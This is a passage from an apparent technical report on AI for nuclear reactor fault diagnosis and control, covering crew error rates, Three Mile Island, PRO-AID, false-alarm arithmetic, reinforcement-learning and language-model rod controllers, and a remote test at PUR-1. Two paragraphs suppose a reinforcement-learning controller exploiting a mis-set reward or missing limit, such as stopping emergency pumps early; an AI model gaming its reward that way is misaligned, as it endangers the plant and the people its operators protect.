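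Approval takes longer when one remote operator oversees ten microreactors. If all ten have trouble at once and each needs three minutes of attention, the last one waits 27 minutes before the operator looks at it, however quickly its AI produced a recommendation. The arrangement is safe only if each reactor can go that long without the operator's attention.

### When waiting is safer

Waiting for more evidence has a cost, and so does acting on a wrong diagnosis. Let p₀ be the chance that the diagnosis is wrong now and p₁ the chance after a further check. If W is the harm from acting on a wrong diagnosis and D is the harm from the delay, waiting is better when

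(p₀ − p₁) × W > D

If a crew isolates the wrong steam generator and takes eight minutes to discover and undo the mistake, feedwater keeps flowing into the damaged one all that time. Eight times as much water flows in as during a one-minute check, so, counting only the water, the check is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 12.5 percentage points. A crew with a fairly reliable diagnosis should therefore act promptly. This calculation leaves out other harms of a mistake, such as losing the use of a healthy generator for cooling, which would favour checking.

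The balance is very different for the last step in the table, stopping the emergency cooling pumps. Stopping them is correct after a tube rupture once the coolant is cold enough and the pressure is under control. If coolant is escaping through a break somewhere else, stopping the pumps can uncover the core. A similar mistake at Three Mile Island melted much of the core. When W is that large, even a small reduction in the chance of error justifies several minutes of checking.

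A scram is the opposite case because even a needless one leaves the reactor shut down, so a crew in serious doubt should not wait for a complete diagnosis. Operators can also choose an action that tests the diagnosis. In an NRC examination scenario, an operator who suspects that a steam generator is damaged may ask to cut off its auxiliary feedwater to help check. If the generator's water level keeps rising, the water must be coming from somewhere else, most likely the reactor. If the suspicion is wrong, the operator can restore the flow.

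A fast misdiagnosis is most dangerous when it determines a series of actions. The AP1000 safety analysis allows for a single wrong or omitted operator action, but it excludes "thought-process errors" that could lead to several. An AI that mistakes one accident for another could make that kind of error by opening the wrong procedure and recommending each step in turn. The faster the crew carried out the steps, the less time anyone would have to notice that the plant was not responding as expected.

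## Accuracy of AI and human diagnosis

Showing that AI diagnoses faults better than crews do requires knowing how often crews misdiagnose them. Accidents are too rare to provide that rate. The NRC once kept a database of real events involving serious human errors. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) reports that analysts completed only about one event a month and had finished about 20 when the work stopped in 2011. The analysts did not include events that crews handled well, so the database could not be used to calculate an error rate.

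### How often crews make mistakes

A human error probability is the chance that people fail at a task. If someone has counted the attempts, it is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Otherwise analysts start from a standard value and adjust it. SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts from 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst then multiplies by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the time available. High stress, for example, doubles the figure. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the method uses

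HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

where N is the standard value and F is all the factors multiplied together. This keeps the result below 1.

Two programmes count errors in full-scale simulators instead. In the NRC's SACADA, a plant's own training staff record whether each crew met each objective of an exercise. In HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, researchers use videos and logs to score much smaller tasks. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses data from both to estimate how often crews would fail at "feed and bleed", a last resort after a plant loses all its feedwater. The crew pumps cold water into the reactor's coolant system and lets hot coolant out through valves.

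In one analysis of the SACADA data, crews failed 2 of 155 comparable monitoring tasks, 4 of 1,169 decisions and 1 of 420 actions. Feed and bleed needs one of each, so the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − 2/155) × (1 − 4/1,169) × (1 − 1/420) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 per cent. Two other analyses of SACADA data gave 3.9 and 6.1 per cent, and HuREX gave 3.9 per cent. Much of the spread comes from the analysts' choices. The 1.9 per cent analysis pooled decisions made in similar conditions and put the chance of a wrong decision at 0.3 per cent. The 6.1 per cent analysis used only decisions made in identical conditions and arrived at 5.3 per cent. The counts are also small: 2 failures in 155 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.6 per cent.

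The HuREX figures suggest that diagnosis is only part of the problem, because even a perfect diagnostic AI would not prevent errors in communicating with someone outside the control room. The chance of such an error is 1.2 per cent, compared with about 0.04 per cent for an error in gathering information, or 0.2 per cent when operators have other urgent work. At the Korean plant, feed and bleed depends on this communication because a worker outside has to power up the valves before it can start.

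Simulator rates also need adjusting before anyone applies them to a real accident. Chang and Franklin list differences in stress, crew make-up and what counts as success. Simulator crews also expect something to go wrong.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's coolant heated up and its pressure rose. This opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the coolant's pressure with a cushion of steam. The reactor scrammed within seconds and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.

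A light on the control panel went out when the valve's electric power went off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, although the light showed only whether the valve had power. Closed valves were also blocking the emergency feedwater, and the crew took eight minutes to discover this. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes.

Two important readings now seemed to contradict each other. The coolant pressure was falling, as it would in a leak, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising, as it would if the system held too much water. The system was in fact losing water. The pressuriser level is normally a good guide to the amount of coolant in the whole system, but it is a very poor one when there is an opening at the top of the pressuriser, because coolant flows towards the opening and steam forming elsewhere pushes more water the same way.

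The crew trusted the pressuriser level reading. They had been trained to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, or "going solid", because without the steam cushion the pressure is hard to control. The emergency cooling pumps had started automatically, but the crew cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

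Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the operators were used to high readings there because the valve had been leaking before the accident. The pressure gauge for the tank that caught the escaping coolant was on the back of the control panels. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held. The main coolant pumps began to shake as steam passed through them, so the operators shut them down, and the top of the core was soon out of the water. The crew closed a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes into the accident, after a newly arrived supervisor reviewed the problem. Much of the core still melted because it lacked enough cooling for hours afterwards.

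Other investigations had blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. The operators had done better than the national average in the licensing process, according to BTW Media. Nobody had prepared them for a leak at the top of the pressuriser.

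In SPAR-H, such conditions can raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. The method has factors of 50 for misleading instruments, 10 for inadequate training and 2 for high stress, which multiply to give an F of 1,000. Choosing the factors after the accident makes a high result almost inevitable. Even so, an average error rate is a poor guide to the accidents in which a correct diagnosis matters most, and so is an AI's average score.

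### When crews recover

Eighteen months earlier, the same type of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators also interrupted the emergency cooling. But after about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed the backup valve, and the core was unharmed. The reactor had been running at low power, which made their mistake less dangerous.

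Crews have also coped with failures that no procedure covered. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through control cables and disabled the emergency cooling of one reactor. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure until condensate pumps, which are not emergency equipment, could keep the core under water.

The simulator data give a rough idea of how often people catch mistakes. In the HuREX data, checks by the operator or a colleague fail to correct 50 to 90 per cent of errors, depending on the task. For other safeguards, Kim and colleagues assume failure rates of 14 to 50 per cent for the shift technical adviser's monitoring and 5 per cent for a new shift taking over. The low rate for a new shift fits what happened at Three Mile Island. In their feed-and-bleed case, the crew had only about 20 minutes, which was too short for either safeguard to count.

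### From sensor readings to a named fault

An AI diagnostic system starts with a recent history of sensor readings, because a single snapshot doesn't show whether a level is rising or falling. Software lines up the readings in time, puts them on a common scale and cuts them into windows. One minute of data from 100 sensors, read once a second, makes a window of 6,000 numbers. The system can then compare the window with examples of past faults or check it against the laws of physics.

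A trained classifier uses examples. Engineers run a simulator through many versions of each fault, varying its size and the reactor's power, and label each run with the correct answer. A neural network adjusts its internal weights until its answers match the labels. For a new window it gives each known fault a score z, and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

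Suppose the system gives a score of 4 to a lost feedwater pump, 1 to a valve that has drifted shut and 0 to a failed flow transmitter. It then diagnoses a lost pump with 94 per cent confidence. An operator can trust that number only if about 94 in every 100 such diagnoses are right, and the system's training does not guarantee this.

*Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) argues for data-driven diagnosis because physical models need assumptions that are usually unrealistic for a system as complicated as a nuclear plant, and collecting expert rules is slow and expensive. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024), however, Argonne engineers Dave, Nguyen and Vilim say that purely data-driven tools may not explain their answers well enough for operators, who need to know why something is wrong before they can correct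 it.

The diagnostic tool PRO-AID builds a model of a healthy system from equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and fits it to data from normal operation. Each equation links several sensors. The difference between its two sides, called the residual, should be close to zero. If it clearly isn't, one of the sensors or components in that equation has a fault. PRO-AID then looks for the fault that would explain the whole pattern of residuals.

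In a simplified example, a feedwater line has two flow meters, A and B, and software can also estimate the flow from the pump's speed and pressure.

| Fault | A compared with B | A compared with pump estimate | B compared with pump estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter A has failed | Differ | Differ | Agree |
| Meter B has failed | Differ | Agree | Differ |
| Pump is worn | Agree | Differ | Differ |

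The pump estimate is what Argonne calls a virtual sensor, a value calculated for something that no instrument measures. Richard Vilim, who leads the work, says virtual sensors almost double the number of process variables available (Menser, 2024, *Staying Ahead of the Curve*). PRO-AID uses a statistical test to allow for noise and for errors in its own model, then lists the possible faults from most to least probable.

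### How PRO-AID has performed

Argonne tested PRO-AID on a liquid-sodium loop at the laboratory. Operators added a false 10 °C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five residuals moved away from zero in a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor. The delay came from the statistical test, which needs enough evidence to rule out noise.

Idaho National Laboratory connected PRO-AID to a full-scale control room simulator and invited licensed operators to use it. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two faults that PRO-AID diagnosed live. One was a small leak in the letdown line, which draws off reactor coolant for cleaning. The other was a leaking seal on a reactor coolant pump.

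| Fault | Time to detect | Diagnosis | Plant alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading in sodium loop | About 1 minute | Correct sensor | Not part of the test |
| Small letdown leak | 18 seconds | Correct line, but no exact location, and unsure whether it was a break or a blockage | After 26 minutes |
| Leaking pump seal | A few seconds | Correct seal | None, because the leak was too small |

The early detection is impressive because a crew that learns of a leak 26 minutes before the first alarm may be able to isolate it and keep the plant running. The diagnosis was less complete because the plant had too few sensors on that line to distinguish a break from a blockage. Ulrich and colleagues suggest that plants may need more instruments to get the full benefit of such a tool.

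Three correct detections can't establish an accuracy rate. A tool that missed half of all faults would still detect all three one time in eight. Argonne National Laboratory says it has also tested PRO-AID on data from two US nuclear utilities and describes the accuracy as "unprecedented", but gives no score. All three faults in the table were small and developed in a plant or loop that was otherwise running normally. None resembled the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, when coolant was boiling and there were several failures at once.

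### Bad sensors and unfamiliar faults

A physics-based tool can handle a single failed sensor well. PRO-AID removes the sensor from its list and recalculates the virtual sensors without it. Two failed sensors are harder to handle. In the feedwater example, if both flow meters fail low by the same amount, their readings match each other but not the pump estimate, which is the same pattern a worn pump produces. The steam generator's water level could distinguish the two faults, but only if engineers have included it in the model.

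Combined faults can also produce a pattern that matches nothing on the list. If meter A fails while the pump is worn, all three comparisons may differ. A well-designed system would report an unknown fault. The basic classifier described above cannot, because its probabilities must add up to 100 per cent across the listed faults, so it still picks one of them, sometimes with high confidence. Designers can add a test for unfamiliar data, but they then have to decide how unfamiliar a reading must be before the system gives no diagnosis.

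PRO-AID does not need its user to supply a list of possible faults, which should help with unfamiliar ones, but it still depends on its model of normal behaviour. Argonne says the software recalibrates itself as the plant changes. This is useful when equipment ages harmlessly, but the software could also come to treat a slow, harmful drift as normal.

### From simulator to plant

Developers train classifiers mostly on simulator data because real plants have had very few accidents. Simulated sensor readings are usually less noisy than real ones, and simulated pumps and valves match the design drawings. If the training and test data come from the same simulator, a high score shows only how well the classifier diagnoses accidents in that simulator.

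The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the simulator used to train operators could not show the pressuriser level rising while the coolant pressure fell. That combination was the central feature of the accident, and a classifier trained on the simulator would have been no better prepared to recognise it than the operators were.

PRO-AID needs less of this training because it learns from data on normal operation, which every plant has in abundance. Ken Thomas of Idaho National Laboratory told Menser that moving the system from one plant to another "would not be a great jump". But when the team switched to a different plant's simulator in 2016, it had to rebuild the software connection and could not run PRO-AID live in time for that year's trial. Instead, the team analysed recorded data beforehand and built the results into the display. The team had solved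 this software integration problem by 2017, but a real plant would require much more integration than a simulator.

### Errors by language models

In the sodium test, Dave and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to explain PRO-AID's findings in plain English. They gave it a description of the loop and the current residuals, and constrained its output to limit false statements. Operators could ask it for the diagnosis or an analysis of one sensor's data, or ask any other question. GPT-4 named the faulty sensor and correctly described a neighbouring sensor as healthy.

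GPT-4's explanations were weaker than its answers. For the healthy sensor, it reported a rising average and increasingly inconsistent readings but concluded that the sensor was working normally. It had treated similar signs in the faulty sensor as evidence of a fault. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, it listed seven by number and omitted F5 without explanation. These explanations would not have given an operator checking the diagnosis a sound reason to accept it. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its errors are a poor guide to how often a current model would make similar ones.

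The damage a language model can do depends on how it is used. If it only rewords a diagnosis PRO-AID has already made, the operator can check the wording against the residuals. Argonne now also uses an image-reading model to convert plant diagrams into input for PRO-AID. A pipe missed at that stage would distort every later diagnosis, although engineers have time to check the converted input before anyone uses it.

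Some newer systems give the language model a larger role. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes software that reads a plant's documents and builds a map of how its parts depend on each other, which operators can then question in ordinary language. The evaluation covers how well the software builds the map and interprets questions, not how often it finds the right fault in a running plant. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a system that sends live data from an experimental rig, along with the operator's question, to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The sample questions include a request to "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". Live data keep the model's information current, but it can still reason wrongly about them, and this system has no separate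 physics-based diagnosis between the model and the operator.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks the plant once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. If 0.1 per cent of those checks give a false alarm, the crew gets about 526 false alarms a year, or one every 17 hours. If the plant has two real events that year and the monitor catches both, only 2 of its 528 alarms are genuine, or about 0.4 per cent.

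The general formula for the chance that an alarm is genuine is

P = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of real faults the monitor catches, f is its false alarm rate and b is the share of checks that coincide with a real fault. In this example b is about 4 in a million, so f dominates the result. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 260,000.

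Overall accuracy is a poor measure for such a monitor. One that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right in 525,598 of its 525,600 checks, an accuracy of 99.9996 per cent.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad readings in a row. Requiring three delays the alarm by two minutes. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 1,900 years if they were independent, but a drifting sensor gives the same wrong reading minute after minute, so the real improvement would be much smaller. A tool that checks readings against each other, as PRO-AID does, can catch some of these cases. Argonne says this keeps false alarms to a minimum, but the tests on the sodium loop and in the simulator did not measure how many remain over months of normal operation.

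The same tool's alarms are far more likely to be genuine once something has clearly gone wrong. If a crew consults it only after unusual events, and half of those involve a real fault, b is 0.5 and 99.9 per cent of its alarms are genuine. AI may therefore be more useful for diagnosing a known upset than for watching a healthy plant, although a crew that waits for an upset loses the early warning that PRO-AID provided in the simulator.

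### Comparing AI with licensed crews

The simulator trials at Idaho National Laboratory come closest to a direct comparison between AI and licensed crews, but they did not measure which was more accurate. In 2016, two three-person crews ran a fault in the letdown system with their usual control board, with a digital version, and with the new operator support system. The fault behaved slightly differently with the support system, and the crews faced much the same problem more than once. A third crew tried the live version in 2017. Ulrich and colleagues judged the sample too small for performance scores and reported the operators' opinions instead.

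The operators, who came from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona according to Menser, found the early diagnoses useful. PRO-AID found the leak 26 minutes before the plant's alarms sounded, but an attentive operator might also notice the falling letdown flow before any alarm. No crew faced the same leak without PRO-AID's help, so the trial did not measure how much sooner PRO-AID found it than an unaided crew would have.

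A classifier's 99 per cent test score and SPAR-H's 1 per cent chance of a wrong diagnosis are not directly comparable, because they measure different things. The classifier picks from a fixed list of simulated faults, while a crew has to notice that something is wrong, decide which instruments to trust and possibly correct its own first guess. A crew following symptom-based emergency procedures can also begin the right response before it has a diagnosis.

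A fair test would give the same unannounced scenarios to crews alone, to the AI alone and to crews using the AI. The scenarios would include failed sensors, combined faults and long stretches in which nothing was wrong. Telling a 2 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 independent runs in each group, far more than any laboratory could arrange with visiting crews. Collecting the runs during routine training would cost less, because plants already put their crews through simulator exercises all year. The SACADA database had gathered about 25,000 results from such training by 2018, each for one crew on one task. An AI could diagnose the same exercises in the background, without the crew seeing its answers, and trainers could score both.

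## AI systems that choose the action

After the crew or the software makes a diagnosis, an operator or a controller must decide how far to move a valve or a control rod. Conventional controllers have made many of these decisions in power plants for decades. The published tests of controllers that learn have taken place in simulators and on small research reactors.

### Cutting power by 10 per cent

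Every controller repeatedly reads the plant's instruments, calculates a command, and sends it to a motor or valve. Types of controller differ in how they calculate the command.

Suppose a crew wants to cut a reactor's power from 100 to 90 per cent. In a simplified reactor, each step the control rods move into the core eventually lowers power by half a percentage point, and half of the remaining drop happens every minute. Inserting the rods 20 steps would therefore make power settle at 90 per cent.

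An ordinary feedback controller does not need to know any of this. Once a minute, it inserts the rods by

u = K × (P − P*)

where P is the measured power, P* is the target and K is a constant that engineers choose. With K set at 1 step per percentage point, the first move is 10 steps. The moves add up over time, so this is the integral term of the feedwater controller's formula.

Predictive control uses a model of the reactor to compare possible moves several minutes ahead. It searches for the series of moves that minimises

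Σ(Pₖ − P*)² + r × Σuₖ²

while staying within limits on power and rod speed. The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second penalises rod movement. The controller makes only the first move in the series, then takes a new reading and calculates again. The table sets r to zero and limits the rods to 12 steps a minute.

| Minute | Feedback: rod movement | Feedback: power | Predictive: rod movement | Predictive: power |
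|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps in | 97.5% | 12 steps in | 97.0% |
| 2 | 7.5 in | 94.4% | 12 in | 92.5% |
| 3 | 4.4 in | 91.7% | 1 in | 90.0% |
| 4 | 1.7 in | 90.0% | 5 out | 90.0% |
| 5 | Almost none | 89.1% | None | 90.0% |
| 6 | 0.9 out | 88.9% | None | 90.0% |

The feedback controller overshoots because it keeps inserting the rods while power is still responding to earlier moves. Power then takes about four more minutes to return to 90 per cent. Engineers could remove most of the overshoot by adding the formula's other term and tuning both constants, so the example doesn't prove that predictive control is better. The advantage of predictive control is that it can plan around a limit before the plant reaches it.

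Predictive control depends on its model but can tolerate a moderate error in it. If each step actually lowers power by 0.6 points, the first move takes power to 96.4 per cent instead of 97. The controller detects the difference in the next reading and revises its plan.

As with the failed feedwater transmitter, neither method can handle a false reading on its own. If the power sensor sticks at 80 per cent, the feedback controller withdraws the rods by 10 steps every minute until an operator or the reactor protection system stops it.

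### When readings are noisy or missing

Many controllers therefore work from an estimate of the plant's state instead of the raw reading. A Kalman filter, a standard method for this, combines a model's prediction with the measurement:

estimate = prediction + G × (measurement − prediction)

G is higher when engineers have more reason to trust the sensor. If the model predicts 97 per cent, the sensor reads 96.4 and G is 0.5, the estimate is 96.7. If no reading arrives, the filter uses the prediction of 97.

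Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, use such a filter to cover gaps in communication with PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The longer a gap lasts, the more the controller depends on the model. The researchers tested their digital twin while operators twice raised the reactor's power from zero to 10 per cent, then to 65 per cent, and brought it back down. The twin's power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2 per cent on average. That error is nearly as large as the whole power change in the example, so a controller could not rely on the predictions for long without fresh readings.

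### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software works out its own rule for choosing actions by trying them and scoring the results. The state is the information the software has about the plant, such as the power, the target and the rod position. The action is the move it makes, and the reward is the score for what happens next. Training aims to maximise the total reward

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

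where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

One basic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each move it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there, and α sets how much the software learns from one trial.

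For the power cut, let the reward be −(P − 90)², so a perfect score is zero. Inserting 12 steps takes power to 97 per cent and earns −49. Suppose the software had valued this move at −80 and values the best next move at −10. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is

−80 + 0.1 × (−49 − 9 + 80) = −77.8

After many more trials, the estimate would approach −54.6, the score of the predictive controller's plan in the table. Both methods end up with the same moves, but the predictive controller calculates them while the reactor is running, and reinforcement learning does most of the calculation beforehand. A real reactor has too many possible states for a table of Q values, so developers usually train a neural network to estimate the values.

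The result depends on how well the designers set the reward and the limits. If they forgot the limit of 12 steps a minute, the best strategy would be to insert the rods 40 steps at once and withdraw them 20 steps one minute later. Power would reach 90 per cent after one minute and stay there, which would earn a perfect score. But it would have fallen twice as fast as the 5 per cent a minute that the US-APWR's ordinary controllers can follow.

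Learning by trial and error involves many bad moves, so the software is trained in a simulator. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) trained software to follow changing demand by turning the control drums of a simulated microreactor. These drums are cylinders with a neutron absorber on one side, and rotating them turns the absorber towards or away from the core.

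Researchers at the University of New Mexico trained a controller to start up a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor producing 1 to 10 megawatts of heat. They used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network chooses the action and others estimate its value. According to *ISNPS Tech Report 105*, the controller set the rods to within 1.6 per cent of their target positions. The error fell to 0.7 per cent when the team loaded the controller onto a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs equipment in many plants. *ISNPS Tech Report 106* describes how the new controller also outperformed an earlier one trained on labelled examples. The team also connected the new controller to a testbed for remote operation.

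The New Mexico team used a real industrial computer but a simulated reactor. Neither that team nor the Michigan and Idaho team that developed the drum controller had a physical protection system to isolate from the software. Their results are evidence that the software can learn a control task, and the New Mexico work also suggests that the finished controller can run on ordinary plant hardware.

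### A language model that writes rod commands

An agent built on a language model usually works in steps. The model reads a description of the situation and writes a request, such as a search or a command. Other software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next step. The PUR-1 digital twin includes an assistant of this kind. It searches operator logs, technical specifications and procedures alongside live data, then shows the user its answer with the source passages and its reasoning. Separate software calculates rod movements.

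Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, used a language model to write the rod command itself. They started with SmolLM2-360M, a very small model with 360 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wrote each power change as a line of eight numbers: the starting power, the target power, and a position, time and speed for each of two groups of control rods, called banks.

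The training examples came from KOMODO, an open-source simulator of pressurised water reactors. In the first phase, the researchers removed the power figures so that the model learned only what valid rod commands look like. In the second, they restored the figures and trained the model to match a command to each power change. When they skipped the first phase, only 0.3 per cent of the model's commands worked.

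In the example of the 10 per cent cut, the model's command might leave bank 1 fully withdrawn at step 180 and move bank 2 from step 100 to step 80 at 0.2 steps a second. KOMODO would then simulate the whole manoeuvre and output the final power. If each step actually lowered power by 0.6 points, the reactor would settle at 88 per cent. Even the simple feedback controller would correct this error, but the model makes no further moves after its command.

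Lee and colleagues call their tests "closed-loop" because the simulator executes the command and they judge the outcome. The term does not imply that the model receives continuous feedback. They use "agentic" to mean that the model chooses among several workable strategies, not that it gathers information and acts repeatedly.

### What the model got wrong

The researchers trained three versions on different amounts of data and tested each on 2,000 new power changes. A run failed if the final power fell outside a tolerance band around the target.

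| Tolerance band | Failures after 1,000 training examples | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 94.0% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| ±5% | 63.1% | 16.1% | 2.6% |
| ±10% | 38.5% | 4.0% | 0% |

More data helped, and the largest version had an average error of 0.61 per cent. Lee and colleagues trained it in six hours on a single consumer graphics card. They also used the same training method on a second, simpler reactor simulator and reported success rates above 94 per cent.

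The largest version still missed the ±5 per cent band 53 times, always when the requested power change was below 10 per cent. In 52 of those runs it moved both banks at once, a strategy that failed in more than two-thirds of the 75 runs that used it. A simple rule rejecting such commands would have prevented all but one of the failures, but would also have blocked 23 commands that worked. One passage in the paper gives the worst error as below 2 per cent, which cannot be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5 per cent.

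Having no failures at ±10 per cent is encouraging, but 2,000 runs are too few to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 670, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below the one in a million that Bye gives for nuclear process control would take about three million runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the test conditions, in which the rods always started in the same positions and every sensor worked.

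Lee and colleagues also compared the model with two simple controllers. One used a single constant to convert the desired power change into a rod movement and succeeded 40.7 per cent of the time at ±5 per cent. The other used six constants for different sizes and directions of change and succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. Neither could take a second reading and correct itself, because KOMODO accepts only one command per run. The researchers acknowledge that better conventional controllers exist and say they are working on a comparison with predictive control. The study is evidence that a small language model can learn this task, but it does not yet show that the model outperforms the controllers plants would otherwise use.

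Matching a reference rod movement is a poor test of a controller, because different movements can produce the same power. In one group of the study's test cases, the model's position for bank 1 differed from the labelled answer by an average of 27 steps, yet the model usually reached the target power. The New Mexico team's figures for rod position have the same limitation, since they don't directly measure how close the power came to its target.

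For practical use, Lee and colleagues propose that the model suggest dozens of possible manoeuvres in a few seconds. A digital twin would test them and an operator would choose one. They describe the model as one component among other safeguards, and say it does not yet handle abnormal operation, faulty sensors or uncertainty in its own output. In this arrangement, the model's speed is useful mainly because it gives the operator more options to compare.

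### The test at Purdue

In July 2026, researchers announced that they had adjusted the power of PUR-1 automatically from Idaho, more than a thousand miles away. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes two stages. A conventional "digital control loop" first adjusted the power, and the team then made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement learning model. The laboratory does not explain whether the model replaced the loop or only guided it.

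In a reactor test at Purdue, software calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the reactor steady. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the live adjustments. The system linked the reactor to high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, called the experiment the first of its kind in the United States.

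Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the size of the power adjustments or names the person who supervised them. Slides by Chatzidakis (2026) list two licensed senior operators and a licensed operator among the staff on a related Purdue project. Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, is one of the senior operators. Without figures for the fluctuations before and after, readers cannot tell how well the learned controller performed or whether it improved on the conventional loop.

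The auxiliary rod is probably the one Theos and colleagues describe in their paper on the digital twin. It contains sheets of indium, which absorbs neutrons, so the reactivity changes slightly as a motor moves the rod through the reactor pool. The researchers measured this effect by moving the rod in small increments while an operator compensated to keep the reactor steady.

This rod belongs to a separate testbed with its own controller. The reactor's control system sends measurements to the digital twin over a one-way link, so the twin cannot send commands back. It sends commands only to the testbed. If the July test used this arrangement, the software could not send commands to the reactor's three main control rods or its safety system. That would fit Ritter's account that the reactor's safety controls can override the software.

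PUR-1 is also a very low-risk place to try this. Its licence limits it to 10 kilowatts of heat (*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, 2025), about 300,000 times less than a large power reactor produces. Natural circulation cools it, and just after a shutdown from full power its fuel would give off roughly 600 watts, less than a domestic kettle uses. The test shows that a learned model can take part in controlling a real chain reaction, but it gives little evidence about whether one could manage pumps, steam and decay heat in a power plant.

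### Delays and forecasts

Remote control adds a delay between reading and action. The PUR-1 twin works on a one-second cycle. In separate tests at Purdue, sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals took about 390 milliseconds, leaving 610 for calculation and display. If a command took as long to travel back, only 220 milliseconds would remain. A one-second delay matters little for small adjustments, because delayed neutrons slow the change in power. It would matter more for larger ones, or if the connection failed halfway through one.

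Chatzidakis describes a more elaborate system for PUR-1 that chooses its actions in stages:

1. Trained models identify what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running steadily, and look for abnormal readings.
2. Written rules limit the actions available.
3. A neural network forecasts what each remaining action would do.
4. A scoring system rates the forecasts, rejects any action that would break a safety limit and chooses the best of the rest.

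For the 10 per cent power cut, the rules would first remove the 40-step move. The forecast would show power staying at 100 per cent with no movement and falling to 97 per cent with 12 steps, so the system would choose the 12 steps. An operator could follow this reasoning more easily than the output of a single neural network. But the choice of action and the final safety check both depend on the same forecast, so an error in it could make a dangerous action look effective and safe.

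Forecasts can also get worse over time. Theos and colleagues warn that the models may need retraining as conditions in the reactor change. Retraining a controller changes how it behaves, so engineers would have to repeat at least some of their tests before using it again.

### Emergency procedures

Holding power steady is much simpler than carrying out an emergency procedure. Researchers at Chosun University in South Korea have trained neural networks to operate safety systems in simulated accidents.

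When a steam generator tube ruptures, some of the work is continuous control, such as releasing steam at the right rate to cool the reactor. A learned controller might do this well, but it would save the crew some effort and little time, because physical limits set the pace of the cooling. Other steps are single decisions with serious consequences, such as which steam generator to isolate and when to stop the emergency cooling pumps.

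If developers reward the software for stopping the leak quickly and train it only on tube ruptures, it could learn to stop the emergency pumps as early as possible, because that reduces the leak. In a different kind of leak, stopping the pumps early could repeat the crew's mistake at Three Mile Island. The developers would have to include other accidents, failed sensors and broken equipment in the training, and penalise core damage far more heavily than delay, but they would still have no score for an accident they had not thought to simulate.

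In the Purdue test, the software could move an auxiliary rod but had no access to the safety system, which kept the test safe. Software that took over the crew's job in an emergency would need that access. In a tube rupture, for example, the crew operates safety equipment, including the emergency pumps and auxiliary feedwater. Designers could limit the software's access by leaving decisions to the crew and its written procedures and giving a learned controller only a narrow task, such as keeping the cooling rate within set limits.

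### Prometheus and a fast reactor

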